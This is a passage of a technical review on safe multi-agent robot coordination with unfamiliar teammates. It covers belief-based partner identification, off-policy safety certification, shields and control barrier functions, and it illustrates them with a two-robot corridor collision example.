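This example is easier than real cases, where the evidence is sometimes misleading. At each step, a left-keeper might drift left with probability two-thirds and right otherwise. Three observations then favour the true type only 74 per cent of the time, so a robot that commits to the more likely side collides in 26 per cent of encounters. Reaching a belief of 99 per cent takes 21 steps on average.

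### Acting on the belief

How an agent chooses its response matters as much as its belief about the teammate's type. *Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method, PLASTIC, which finds the most likely type and plays the response trained for it. The paper's own method, ATPO, combines the responses to all types, weighting each by the belief in that type. If the belief in type $k$ is 0.89, the response to that type gets a weight of 0.89 when ATPO computes the probability of each action.

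Under a collision limit, blending the responses to each type can be worse than choosing one. After three steps in the corridor, a robot that follows the likelier type has an 11 per cent risk of a collision. A robot that keeps left with probability 8/9 and right with probability 1/9 has a risk of $2 \times \frac{8}{9} \times \frac{1}{9}$, or about 20 per cent. Neither robot ever waits, because waiting is not the best response to either type. A robot with a cost budget should compare the expected cost of each action under its belief and wait until one side is safe enough. With a limit of 0.01, it should move only once its belief in one type reaches 99 per cent.

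ATPO also lets an agent identify its team without observing the full state or its teammates' actions. The agent computes how likely its own observations would be under each entry in its library. Each entry combines a team with a task, since the agent may know neither. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on 70 problems from 11 domains. *RecBayes* (2025) needs neither states nor teammate actions, even during training. It trains a recurrent network to recognise known teams from partial observations, in environments with up to nearly a million states.

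Poor observations slow identification. If the sensors reduce the evidence per step from 2:1 to 1.3:1, reaching a belief of 99 per cent takes 18 steps instead of seven, even when every observation supports the correct identification.

### Partners that are missing from the list or change their minds

An agent's beliefs about its teammate's type always add up to 1, so it can become confident in a type that is only the least bad fit. Suppose a courier robot swings left before turning right into a doorway. If the agent's list contains only left-keepers and right-keepers, then after seven steps of drifting left it is 99 per cent sure that the courier is a left-keeper, and the two collide. Designers can add a catch-all type that acts almost at random, and have the agent wait when it believes it has met one. This would detect partners who behave erratically, but not the courier, whose first seven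 steps look exactly like a left-keeper's.

Partners may also change their behaviour during an episode. The agent in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) keeps a running belief over its teammate's current skill, and each update allows for the chance that the skill has changed. Allowing for change limits how confident an agent can be. If the corridor partner may switch sides with a probability of 5 per cent per step, observations that favour one side by 2 to 1 cannot raise the robot's belief above about 95 per cent. The robot could then meet a limit of 0.1 but not one of 0.01, however long it watched. With a switching probability of 1 per cent, the maximum belief is about 99 per cent.

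### Adaptive agents and their first games

Recent systems learn to adapt without an explicit list of types. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained a Coordination Transformer, a network of the kind used in language models, to choose actions using records of recent games. The training data came from 36 partner policies, most trained with hidden preferences, such as a dislike of picking up dishes. Each partner had a companion policy trained as its best response. The network learned to predict the companion's action from five recorded games and a new state. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so it adapts only through the records it is given.

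The agent has no records of a new partner, so it plays the first game with an empty context. In five *Overcooked* kitchens, its returns rose over roughly the first 15 games and then stayed level. Its average return over 50 games per partner was 68.8, compared with 56.3 for the best competing method in the main comparison. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it had no advantage over the best population-trained agents.

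Wang and colleagues also changed the partner without warning, and the agent needed one to six games (3.7 on average) to reach its usual return with the new one. Longer records did not remove this delay. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the return rose from 33.9 with one recorded game to 41.1 with five, but fell to 36.0 with seven, probably because the oldest games no longer reflected how the pair was playing.

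In a test, 36 people each played eight consecutive games with each of four agents. The Coordination Transformer had the highest average return, 63.5 compared with 53.0 for the next best, and half the participants chose it as the best partner.

The reported results are returns, football goals and people's ratings, which don't measure how much harm the agent caused while it was still adapting. Averages over 50 games would hide this harm anyway. Suppose an agent collides in 20 per cent of its first 15 games and in 1 per cent afterwards. On average, it would have three collisions in those 15 games and 0.35 in the next 35. A robot that meets each visitor only once would always have the higher collision rate. Tests of adaptive agents should therefore report constraint violations separately for the first game, the second and so on.

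Wang and colleagues warn that adaptation can also create risk, because agents may adjust too closely to short-term behaviour and reinforce unsafe habits. In the corridor, a robot whose partner has jumped aside five times might learn that it never needs to slow down.

### Choosing among specialists

Ni and colleagues' agent adapts within a single game, which shortens the risky period but doesn't remove it. They sort the training partners into groups and train one specialist policy for each group. Two partners count as similar if each does well with the other's usual teammate, measured as the return of the two mixed pairs divided by that of the two original pairs.

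The agent then uses several networks to predict the partner's next high-level action, such as taking an onion from the pile. One network was trained on all the partners, and each of the others on a single group. At every step, the agent follows the specialist for the group whose network's predictions have so far agreed most closely with those of the network trained on all the partners.

In seven kitchens with ten unfamiliar partners, this method earned a higher average reward than a single policy trained for every partner. It matched or beat that policy in six of the kitchens when the agents could see everything, and in all seven when they could not. Accumulating evidence for longer and choosing a specialist more often both helped.

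Ni and colleagues measured reward and how often the agent chose the same action as the partner's original teammate, but they did not measure harm. A higher match rate does not always mean a higher reward, since one competing method matched the original teammate's actions more often than theirs but earned a lower average reward. Like the measure of divergence between partners, the match rate gives no extra weight to actions that affect safety.

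The agent is least safe at the start of the game, when it has no evidence about its partner and picks a specialist at random. If it has one specialist for partners who keep left and one for partners who keep right, an immediate meeting in the corridor would end in a collision half the time. Designers could have the agent start with a cautious policy, such as one trained for the worst partner, and switch once the evidence is strong enough. They could also group partners by cost as well as return, because partners that deliver equally fast can still require different precautions.

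A small game in the same paper shows when an agent can identify its teammate cautiously and lose little reward. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob gains 1 point for guessing the number correctly, loses 1 for a wrong guess, and scores 0 if he declines to guess. He learns the true number after each of the 16 rounds. If Alice uses a different signal for each number, Bob can decline whenever he sees a new signal and still learn its meaning. After three such rounds he can deduce the meaning of the fourth signal, so he can avoid every wrong guess and score at least 13 points. This works because Alice reveals her convention while Bob does nothing. In the corridor, a partner that also waits reveals much less, and the two robots may wait for a long time.

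### Partners that learn too

So far the partner's policy has not changed in response to the agent. Real partners often learn too, and then even unlimited observation may not be enough for the agent to learn to cooperate with them. In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove this limit for repeated matrix games, in which players choose actions simultaneously each round and a fixed table sets their rewards. No learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every possible adaptive partner in these games, even if the partner is guaranteed to cooperate with some fixed strategy.

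A simple illustration, which is not their proof, uses two partners. The first keeps left forever if the ego robot keeps left at their first meeting, and otherwise behaves unpredictably afterward. The second does the same with right. The first would cooperate perfectly with a robot that always kept left, and the second with one that always kept right. But a robot can't tell the partners apart before the first meeting and can't recover from a wrong choice there, so no robot can be sure of succeeding with both.

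Loftin and Oliehoek therefore discuss weaker requirements, such as requiring the agent to cooperate only with partners that adapt rationally to its behaviour. This would exclude the two partners above, which give up reward for no reason.

The result concerns cooperation, not safety cost. A robot that always waits in the corridor never cooperates, but it also never collides with either unforgiving partner. An agent with a safe fallback may therefore be able to stay within a cost limit even with partners it can never learn to work with. Without one, a partner that reacts badly to a single early mistake could make the limit impossible to guarantee.

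### Testing policies on recorded episodes

An agent that identifies its teammate during an episode always has to take some early steps before it knows who the teammate is. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) instead checks the policy before deployment. It builds on the 2019 Seldonian framework, in which the user defines acceptable behaviour and the maximum tolerable probability of error, and the algorithm returns a solution only if it passes a statistical test.

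Zorzi and colleagues give the example of a warehouse where a company controls only one of the robots. The company has records of past episodes with the other robots, a set of candidate policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_\ell$ for its own robot, and a list of possible teammate types. A function $g$ scores desirable behaviour, so a higher value is safer. To express a cost budget, the designers can set $g(\pi)$ to $d - J_C(\pi)$, which is at least zero exactly when the expected cost is within the budget. The aim is then to find the candidate with the highest return that satisfies

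$$\Pr\left(g(\pi) \ge 0\right) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

For a given policy and team, $g(\pi)$ is a fixed number. The probability is over the recorded data, which might by chance make an unsafe policy look safe. With $\delta = 0.05$, the chance of this mistake should be at most 5 per cent. The constraint limits only expected cost, so a policy that passes may still collide occasionally.

The algorithm works as follows:

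1. Split the recorded episodes into two parts.
2. Use the first part to estimate how the environment responds to joint actions, by counting how often each state followed another.
3. Use the same part to choose a type for each teammate.
4. Predict how each candidate would behave with these teammates.
5. Use the second part to correct the predictions and calculate a lower confidence bound on $g$ for each candidate.
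6. Discard every candidate whose bound fails the test, and return the remaining one with the highest estimated return. If none remains, return "no solution".

For step 3, the algorithm picks the type that makes the teammate's recorded actions most likely:

$$\hat\psi = \arg\max_{\psi_k} \sum_{(s,a)} \log \psi_k(a \mid s).$$

If all types were equally likely beforehand, this type has the highest belief under Bayes' rule. The evidence here can come from thousands of episodes, rather than the three steps in the corridor robot example.

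### Estimating what a candidate would have done

The records come from other policies, so the designers have to estimate how a candidate would have scored without running it. One way is to reweight the recorded episodes. If the recording policy $\mu$ kept left a quarter of the time and the candidate always keeps left, an encounter where the recorded robot kept left counts four times and any other counts zero. Over several steps, these ratios multiply:

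$$w_t = \prod_{u \le t} \frac{\pi_i(a_u^{\text{ego}} \mid s_u)}{\mu(a_u^{\text{ego}} \mid s_u)}.$$

Long episodes can therefore have very large weights. A ratio of only 1.2 per step compounds to about 95 over 25 steps, and a few episodes then dominate the estimate.

The doubly robust estimator reduces this problem by starting from a prediction. Let $\hat V_i(s)$ be the predicted future score of candidate $i$ from state $s$, and $\hat Q_i(s, a^{\text{ego}})$ the prediction when the ego agent first takes action $a^{\text{ego}}$. Both predictions use the estimated teammate types. The estimate from one recorded episode is

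$$\hat g_i = \sum_t \gamma^t \left[ w_{t-1}\hat V_i(s_t) + w_t\left(g(s_t,a_t) - \hat Q_i(s_t,a_t^{\text{ego}})\right)\right],$$

where the weight before the first step is 1. The second term corrects the prediction by the amount that it missed in the recorded episode.

In a single corridor encounter without waiting, a safe pass scores 1 and a collision scores 0. If the partner keeps left 90 per cent of the time, a candidate that always keeps left has a true average score of 0.9. Reweighting alone turns each recorded encounter into either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 1.67. With an accurate prediction of 0.9, the doubly robust estimates are 0.9, 1.3 or −2.7, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The doubly robust method therefore needs about an eighth as many encounters as reweighting alone for the same precision.

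If the model had wrongly predicted 0.5, the estimates would vary more, but their average would still be 0.9. In general, the estimator is right on average if either the recording policy or the model is known exactly, which explains its name. Zorzi and colleagues assume that the recording policy is known, so a wrong or incomplete list of types makes the estimates noisier and the algorithm more likely to refuse, but does not bias the estimates towards making an unsafe policy look safe.

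### The confidence bound and the refusal

An average from limited data can be too high by chance, so the algorithm subtracts a safety margin. The familiar version uses Student's t-distribution. With $m$ estimates that have mean $\bar g$ and standard deviation $s$, the standard lower bound is

$$\bar g - \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\; t_{m-1,\,1-\delta},$$

where the last factor comes from the t-distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom.

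The formula printed in the paper has $\sqrt{s/m}$ instead of $s/\sqrt{m}$, as does an earlier preprint by Zorzi and colleagues. This is probably a misprint, since the formula would be correct if $s$ stood for the variance. If the researchers' program used the printed formula, the test would be too lenient whenever the standard deviation $s$ is above 1. With $s = 4$, for example, the margin would be half the correct size.

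The t bound also assumes that the average of the estimates roughly follows a normal distribution, which may be untrue with little data. The alternative is an empirical Bernstein bound, which makes no such assumption but needs estimates that are never negative. Zorzi and colleagues achieve this by adding a constant to every estimate and subtracting it again at the end. If $\xi$ is a single cap on the shifted estimates and nothing exceeds it, their formula simplifies to

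$$\bar g - s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} - \frac{7\,\xi \ln(2/\delta)}{3(m-1)}.$$

The algorithm also divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates, because testing more policies makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by chance. If 20 unsafe candidates each had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, at least one would pass 64 per cent of the time.

In the corridor example, the two bounds can lead to different decisions. Suppose the designers have 1,000 recorded encounters, four candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, and they require a safe pass in at least 80 per cent of encounters. For the candidate that always keeps left, the average estimate is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.6. The t bound is about 0.86, so the candidate passes the safety test. The Bernstein bound, with a cap of 4, is about 0.79, so the algorithm rejects it. More data would shrink the gap between each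 bound and the average estimate.

### Three tests

Zorzi and colleagues compared their method with a baseline that skips the safety test and picks the candidate with the highest estimated return. They also ran the safety test with an estimator that reweights the records but does not model the teammates.

In Chain World, three agents move along a chain of ten states. They advance if all choose action 0, return to the start for a small reward if all choose action 1, and stay where they are if they disagree. Reaching the end brings a large reward. The constraint requires a minimum level of agreement.

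The second test was a version of Blackjack in which two players must choose the same action before anyone draws a card, and the constraint was again on agreement. The third was Level-Based Foraging, the food-gathering task, and the constraint was a minimum return.

| | Chain World | Two-player Blackjack | Level-Based Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10 states | 8,192 state-action pairs | over 31,000 state-action pairs |
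| Constraint measured | agreement | agreement | return |
| Tolerated chance of error | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Unreliable choices without the safety test | 10–25% | frequent | none from about 5,000 episodes |
| Unreliable choices with the Bernstein bound | none | none | none |
| Data needed to return a policy | sometimes as few as 20 episodes | about 5,000 episodes | about 5,000 episodes |

In Chain World, the t bound returned a policy about a quarter of the time with only 20 episodes, and none of these policies was unreliable. The guarantee itself is weaker than this result, because it allowed errors in 15 per cent of cases, within the range of the baseline's actual error rate. With 60 runs at each dataset size, zero errors are consistent with a true error rate of up to about 5 per cent.

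In Blackjack, the t bound occasionally selected an unreliable policy when there was very little data. The estimator without a teammate model never returned a policy, even with 10,000 episodes, which shows how much the method gains from the list of types. In Level-Based Foraging, the t bound returned a policy about 75 per cent of the time with 10,000 episodes.

The foraging test is less relevant to safety because the constraint and the objective were the same quantity. Once there was enough data to estimate returns accurately, the candidate with the highest return met the minimum, and the baseline stopped making mistakes. In Chain World, where the constraint could conflict with reward, the baseline made mistakes at every dataset size. A collision limit is more like the constraint in Chain World, since the fastest policy is often not the safest.

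No test measured physical harm. Agreement is a reasonable proxy for some coordination failures, but not for collisions in general. Two robots in a corridor agree perfectly if both wait or both keep left, but a robot can move past a waiting partner safely without any agreement.

### What the certificate covers

A policy that passes has been tested for the teammates in the records. Zorzi and colleagues assume that these teammates choose actions the same way when the robot is deployed as they did during recording. This is why the weights above contain only the ego agent's action probabilities. The full ratio would also contain the teammate's, but if the teammate has not changed, they cancel between the numerator and denominator.

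When the partner changes, the partner's action probabilities do not cancel in the importance weights. Suppose the recorded partner kept left 99 per cent of the time and the new one keeps right 99 per cent of the time. Correcting for the change would multiply the weight of each encounter where the old partner kept right by 99, and the weight of every other encounter by about 0.01. About ten recorded encounters in every thousand would then supply almost all the evidence. Without the correction, a certificate for a robot that always keeps left would still be valid for the old partner but useless for the new one.

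The teammate's behaviour must also not depend on which policy the ego agent follows. The method can handle a person who steps aside when the robot comes close, since the robot's position is part of the state. But it cannot handle a person who learns over several days that the new robot tends to give way, and so starts to cut in front of it.

Collecting the records is also risky. If the recording policy collides in 1 per cent of episodes, gathering 5,000 episodes produces about 50 collisions, and each new teammate requires new records. The method therefore suits a warehouse with the same robots every day better than a street where each encounter involves somebody new. It is also hard to apply to larger problems at present, because it calculates the predictions exactly, state by state. Zorzi and colleagues tried neural networks and another approximation without success.

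Designers might combine the two approaches by certifying one policy for each partner type and having the robot choose between them based on its belief about its partner's type. The certificates would not cover that choice. Suppose each corridor policy has a certified collision risk of at most 1 per cent with its own type and always collides with the other. If the robot chooses after three steps, when it is 89 per cent sure of its partner's type, the overall risk could be about 12 per cent. Designers would have to test the whole system, including the first few steps, with partners of every type.

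### How many partners to test

A claim about partners in general needs a random sample of partners. Suppose a share $p$ of all future partners would cause a constraint violation, meaning here an expected cost above the budget. The chance of drawing $n$ partners without finding one of them is $(1-p)^n$. If the test finds none, the largest share that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

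$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 30 partners this gives 9.5 per cent, so an agent could pass with all 30 and still violate the constraint with nearly one partner in ten.

| Partners tested, with no violation | Violating share still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Wang and colleagues used ten to fifteen simulated partners per kitchen, and Ni and colleagues used ten. Even if these studies had measured violations and found none, a test with ten partners would leave open the possibility of violations with up to about a quarter of partners. The same result with the 36 people in the Coordination Transformer study would lower that limit to 8 per cent.

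Running more episodes with the same partners can establish whether each one is over budget, but it does not improve these figures. If the budget is 0.01 collisions per episode, the designers need 299 episodes without a collision to say with 95 per cent confidence that a partner is within the limit. For 30 partners, that comes to almost 9,000 episodes.

The calculation also assumes that the tested partners are independent random draws from the population the agent will meet. Thirty robots running the same software count as one partner. Simulated partners chosen for their variety, like those of Wang and colleagues, may expose more weaknesses than a random sample, but designers can't determine from their number how common violations will be among real partners. If a new product or a different group of users later changes the population, the designers need a new sample.

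## Run-time safety filters that do not rely on the teammate

Just before a robot acts, a run-time safety filter tests the action its policy proposes against a safety rule and replaces the action if it breaks the rule. The filter works even when the robot has no records of its teammate. Designers mostly use filters to enforce hard constraints, rather than average cost budgets like those of Du and colleagues.

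A filter can work even when the policy it filters is poor, which is useful if a new teammate has led the policy into unfamiliar situations. But the safety of an action often depends on what the teammate does in the same step, so the filter's designers have to assume something about how the teammate will act.

### Shields and the conventions inside them

A shield is a filter that designers compute from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) notes that any policy under a shield is safe during learning and after deployment. With several agents, this holds only if the shield covers all of their actions.

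*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) starts from a central shield for the whole team. A program computes the shield by solving a game in which the environment presents a situation and the team responds with a joint action. The shield allows only joint actions after which the team will always have another safe response. It therefore blocks some actions long before an accident. For example, it would make a car heading for a cliff brake well before the edge.

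A central shield needs every agent's chosen action before any agent acts, so the agents must communicate. A decentralised shield gives each agent its own list of allowed actions, chosen so that every combination of listed actions is safe. Melcer and colleagues' algorithm builds these lists by starting with one safe joint action and trying to add actions for each agent in turn. It rejects any action that would create an unsafe combination.

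In the corridor, the result depends on which joint action the algorithm starts from. The table assumes that the algorithm considers robot 1's actions first.

| Starting joint action | Robot 1 may | Robot 2 may |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep left | keep left or wait | keep left or wait |
| Both keep right | keep right or wait | keep right or wait |
| Both wait | keep left, keep right or wait | only wait |

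Each row is a valid shield, and the starting action is arbitrary. But if robot 1 uses the shield from the first row and robot 2 the one from the second, they can collide while both obeying their shields. The last row gives robot 1 what Melcer and colleagues call "right of way", and two robots that both have it can also collide. So a decentralised shield can contain a convention, as a policy trained by self-play can.

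Within a matched team, the lists restricted the agents only slightly. In a test where two agents had to swap places on a grid without colliding, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions and the decentralised one allowed 22.07. No collisions occurred with either shield. Without shields, the average number of collisions in 100 test episodes ranged from 0 to 12.3, depending on the map and starting positions.

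The difference was larger in a task with momentum, where the agents had to avoid colliding or drifting too far apart. When they started at random positions and could not see each other's speed, unshielded agents averaged 115.7 violations per 100 episodes, compared with none for shielded agents. In these tests, either both agents had matching shields or neither had one, so the results of zero violations do not apply to a shielded agent with an unshielded partner.

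The model can also be wrong. Melcer and colleagues report "subtle but serious bugs" in several of their early models. A shield computed from a faulty model may allow unsafe actions even within the original team.

### Promises that a stranger has not made

Designers can avoid relying on the convention by allowing an action only if it is safe whatever the teammate does. In the corridor, each robot is then allowed only to wait, so neither gets past.

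*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses contracts to recover some of the lost freedom. A contract has one promise per agent, and each agent's shield may rely on the other agents' promises. Before training, a program checks all the promises in a contract together and approves the contract only if the promises guarantee the safety rule and the agents can always keep them. During training, the agents try different approved contracts and increasingly use those that bring more reward.

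One of the test tasks, Pressure Plate, shows why promises help. Two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. The runner can cross if the holders promise to stay. If they might leave at any time, the runner's shield has to keep it out of the doorways and everything beyond them, so it can never finish.

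For three of the six test tasks, Adalat and colleagues found that no set of independent shields could enforce the chosen rule. Their experiments compared reward, and where ordinary decentralised shields existed, agents with contracts earned more than agents with those shields. Safety was established by a proof, which requires every agent to choose only actions that its own shield allows. If another developer's robot replaces a holder and steps off its plate, the door closes behind the runner. The runner's shield worked correctly, but it let the runner in because the contract required the holder to stay on its plate, and the new robot is not bound by that contract.

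### Two robots that have to brake

The cost of relying on a teammate is easier to measure when robots cannot stop instantly. Suppose two robots drive straight at each other at 2 metres per second, and each can brake at 2 metres per second squared. A robot that starts braking now takes one second to stop and travels

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{2^2}{2 \times 2} = 1 \text{ metre}.$$

If both robots brake immediately, a gap of 2 metres is enough. If only the ego robot brakes, it travels 1 metre before stopping, while the teammate covers 2 metres in the same second. The ego robot therefore needs a gap of 3 metres to stop before contact, and the teammate may still hit it a moment later.

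A guarantee of "no collision while the ego robot is moving" is weaker than a guarantee of "no collision", because a teammate can still hit the robot when it is stopped. The distinction may matter for deciding who was at fault, and a stopped robot adds nothing to the force of the impact. But a collision counts against a constraint on joint outcomes whether or not the robot was moving.

To avoid contact with a teammate that never brakes, the ego robot has to move out of the way. If it can steer past the teammate, it may need little room. In a narrow corridor it has to reverse, and with the same acceleration it needs two seconds to go from 2 metres per second forwards to 2 metres per second backwards. The gap shrinks by 4 metres in that time, then stays constant as long as the ego robot has free space behind it.

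| What the robots do | Gap needed | What the gap guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Both brake | 2 m | no collision |
| Only the ego robot brakes | 3 m | no collision while the ego robot is moving |
| The ego robot brakes and then reverses | 4 m | no collision until it runs out of space |

If designers add a filter to only one robot after training, it may stop in places where its old teammates never saw it stop. The filtered robot is then an unfamiliar partner to its own team, and a teammate that relied on it to keep moving could run into it.

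### An inequality with two agents in it

A control barrier function turns rules like these into a limit on the robot's controls. Designers choose a function $h$ of the situation that is positive when the robots have room to spare and zero at the edge of safety. The filter then requires

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. At each moment, the filter picks the controls closest to the policy's choice that satisfy the inequality.

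When both agents move, both affect the margin. For positions $x_1$ and $x_2$, the inequality becomes

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_1}\,\dot x_1 + \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_2}\,\dot x_2 \ge -\alpha h.$$

The ego robot controls only the first term. Suppose, for simplicity, that the robots can change speed instantly, $\alpha$ is 1 per second, and $h$ is the gap minus a fixed safety distance. If they approach each other at speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$, the condition is $v_1 + v_2 \le h$. When $h$ is 3 metres, their combined speed may be at most 3 metres per second, but the inequality does not determine how that speed is divided between them.

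In reciprocal collision avoidance, each agent in a pair makes half of the necessary evasive manoeuvre, as Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*. The method needs no central controller, and it scales to many agents, as long as each can assume that all the others follow the same rule.

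Paine, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, use a worst-case split for uncrewed boats. They replace the teammate's term with the lowest value that its physical limits allow, so the ego boat must satisfy the inequality by itself. In the simplified corridor, if the teammate's top speed is 2 metres per second, the ego robot must keep $v_1 \le h - 2$.

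| Margin $h$ | Combined speed allowed | Ego robot's limit, equal split | Ego robot's limit, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 4 m/s | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 3 m | 3 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 2 m | 2 m/s | 1 m/s | must stop |
| 1 m | 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s | must reverse at 1 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | must stop | must reverse at 2 m/s |

If the ego robot follows the equal split but the teammate keeps driving at 2 metres per second, a margin of 3 metres shrinks to zero in about 1.1 seconds, just as the ego robot slows to a halt. The teammate keeps coming. The worst-case limit would have kept the margin positive, but as the last row shows, the ego robot must be able to retreat as fast as the teammate can advance. Paine and colleagues explicitly assume this, and also assume that the ego boat knows the other boat's position and heading, and its maximum speed and turning rate.

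Constraints can conflict when a robot has several neighbours. If one robot approaches from the front and another from behind, one constraint may require the ego robot to reverse and the other may require it to drive forwards. *Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2025) presents a filter that can relax some constraints when several apply at once and gives priority to the most critical neighbours. The simulated vehicles did not collide, but relaxing a constraint gives up its guarantee.

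### Safety as an equilibrium

Some methods train agents to stay safe at every step instead of adding a filter afterwards. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) gives each agent a safety policy, trained only to keep the team out of forbidden states, and a task policy, trained to earn reward. A situation counts as recoverable if the team would stay safe forever once every agent switched to its safety policy.

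Let $x$ be the current state, $u_i$ agent $i$'s action and $u_{-i}$ the actions of the others. The actions open to agent $i$'s task policy are

$$U_i(x, u_{-i}) = \{\,u_i : V_h(f(x, u_i, u_{-i})) \ge 0\,\},$$

where $f$ gives the next state and $V_h$ is at least zero if that state is recoverable. Agents update their policies one at a time, each choosing the best action from its own set while the others stay fixed.

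Li and Azizan prove that an idealised version of this procedure converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no agent can raise the team's return by changing only its own policy while keeping to the actions that are safe given what the others do. It is called "generalised" because each agent's options depend on the others' choices, which is not the case in an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

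The safety guarantee no longer holds when someone replaces an agent, because the set $U_i$ takes the teammates' current actions as given and relies on their safety policies for any later recovery. Suppose the two braking robots are 2.5 metres apart. If both safety policies brake, the state is recoverable, so the ego robot's task policy may enter it. If a new teammate does not brake, the robots collide after about 0.8 seconds, while the ego robot is still moving at roughly 0.4 metres per second.

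An equilibrium guarantees only that none of these agents would gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. It does not limit the damage if one of them changes anyway, and a robot from another developer may never have been part of the equilibrium. The corridor also has at least two such equilibria, one for each convention.

In their experiments, Li and Azizan used neural networks and Lagrange multipliers to approximate the procedure. The agents controlled different joints of simulated walking robots. In six set-ups with five runs each, the method earned more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, generally with fewer violations of limits on posture and speed. All the agents had trained together, so the results do not show what happens when one is replaced by a teammate the others have not trained with.

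Designers could remove the dependence on teammates by defining a state as recoverable only if the ego robot can stay safe whatever the teammate does within its physical limits. In the narrow corridor, the robots would then need to be at least 4 metres apart, with free space behind the ego robot. If the ego robot cannot reverse or steer past the teammate, no gap is large enough to rule out a collision with a teammate that never stops.

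### What each assumption buys

The methods so far differ mainly in how much they assume about the teammate. The distances in the table come from the braking example.

| Assumption about the teammate | Guarantee | Loss of performance | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| It runs the same filter | no collision | small, since a gap of 2 m is enough | the teammate has no filter, or one with a different convention |
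| It stays within known physical limits | no collision if the ego robot can get away, otherwise none while it is moving | gaps of 3 to 4 m, and robots that block each other | the limits are wrong, or the ego robot has no room to escape |
| It may do anything | none about contact, only limits on the ego robot's own behaviour, such as a speed cap | the ego robot has to move slowly or keep away from others | the teammate hits it anyway |

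Even a probabilistic guarantee can depend heavily on the agents having matching filters. *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives each agent a backup policy for when random disturbances use up the safety margin. If a pair loses its margin with probability at most $\rho$, and the backup policies then prevent a collision with probability at least $p_B$, the chance of a collision is at most $(1-p_B)\rho$. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $p_B = 0.95$, this bound is 0.5 per cent.

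The value of $p_B$ assumes that both agents switch to their backups, and the paper notes that backup policies often require agreement in advance. If the teammate has no backup policy, the same argument guarantees only a collision risk of at most $\rho$, or 10 per cent, provided that the new teammate does not make losing the margin more likely.

Physical limits are a weaker assumption, but designers still have to get them right. If they assume a top speed of 2 metres per second but the teammate approaches at 3 metres per second, the ego robot needs 4 metres instead of 3 metres to stop before contact.

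The phrase "whatever the teammate does" also assumes limits on the teammate, which can differ between settings. In a grid game, it covers every move the rules allow. With robots, the teammate's speed must be limited, because otherwise no distance would give the ego robot time to stop.

### Robots that stop moving

The main drawback of worst-case filters is that they can stop all the agents from moving. If both robots in the simplified corridor follow the limit $v_1 \le h - 2$, they slow down as they approach and stop with 2 metres of margin between them. Neither can get past, although both would have given way. In a busy hallway, where someone is nearly always within that distance, a robot with this filter would make little progress.

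In 2010, Trautman and Krause described the freezing robot problem, in which a robot that treats people as moving obstacles and allows for enough uncertainty about their paths can find every way forward unsafe. They argued that better predictions of each person's path do not solve the problem, because people in a crowd make room for one another. They proposed that the robot model how its own movements and theirs adapt to each other.

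*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) divides the environment into areas with separate shields, and an agent can cross a border only if both shields approve. Otherwise, it stays where it is. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents get stuck at these borders because the shields do not share information and reject even safe moves.

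Modelling cooperation lets the robot move again, but its safety then depends on the model. Even the modest assumption that the teammate will brake at half strength, 1 metre per second squared, can help. If it holds, the teammate stops within 2 metres and the ego robot within 1, so a gap of 3 metres rules out a collision. If the teammate never brakes, the same gap only ensures that the ego robot is at rest by the time they collide. The 3 metres would also be enough for a teammate that brakes at full strength but reacts half a second late.

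A robot could infer its teammate's type and use that to decide how much cooperation to assume, but a teammate that has given way ten times might still not give way the next time.

### Filtered agents among unfiltered ones

Barthel Sorensen and colleagues tested filtered aircraft against simulated pursuers that did not cooperate. Their filter uses the adversarial time to collision, the shortest time another aircraft would need to reach the filtered aircraft if it tried as hard as its limits allow while the filtered aircraft kept its course and speed. The filter acts when this time becomes too short, even if the two aircraft are not on a collision course.

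This measure is conservative about the other agent. In the braking example, a teammate 3 metres away could reach the ego robot in 0.75 seconds if neither slowed down, or in 1 second if the ego robot braked immediately.

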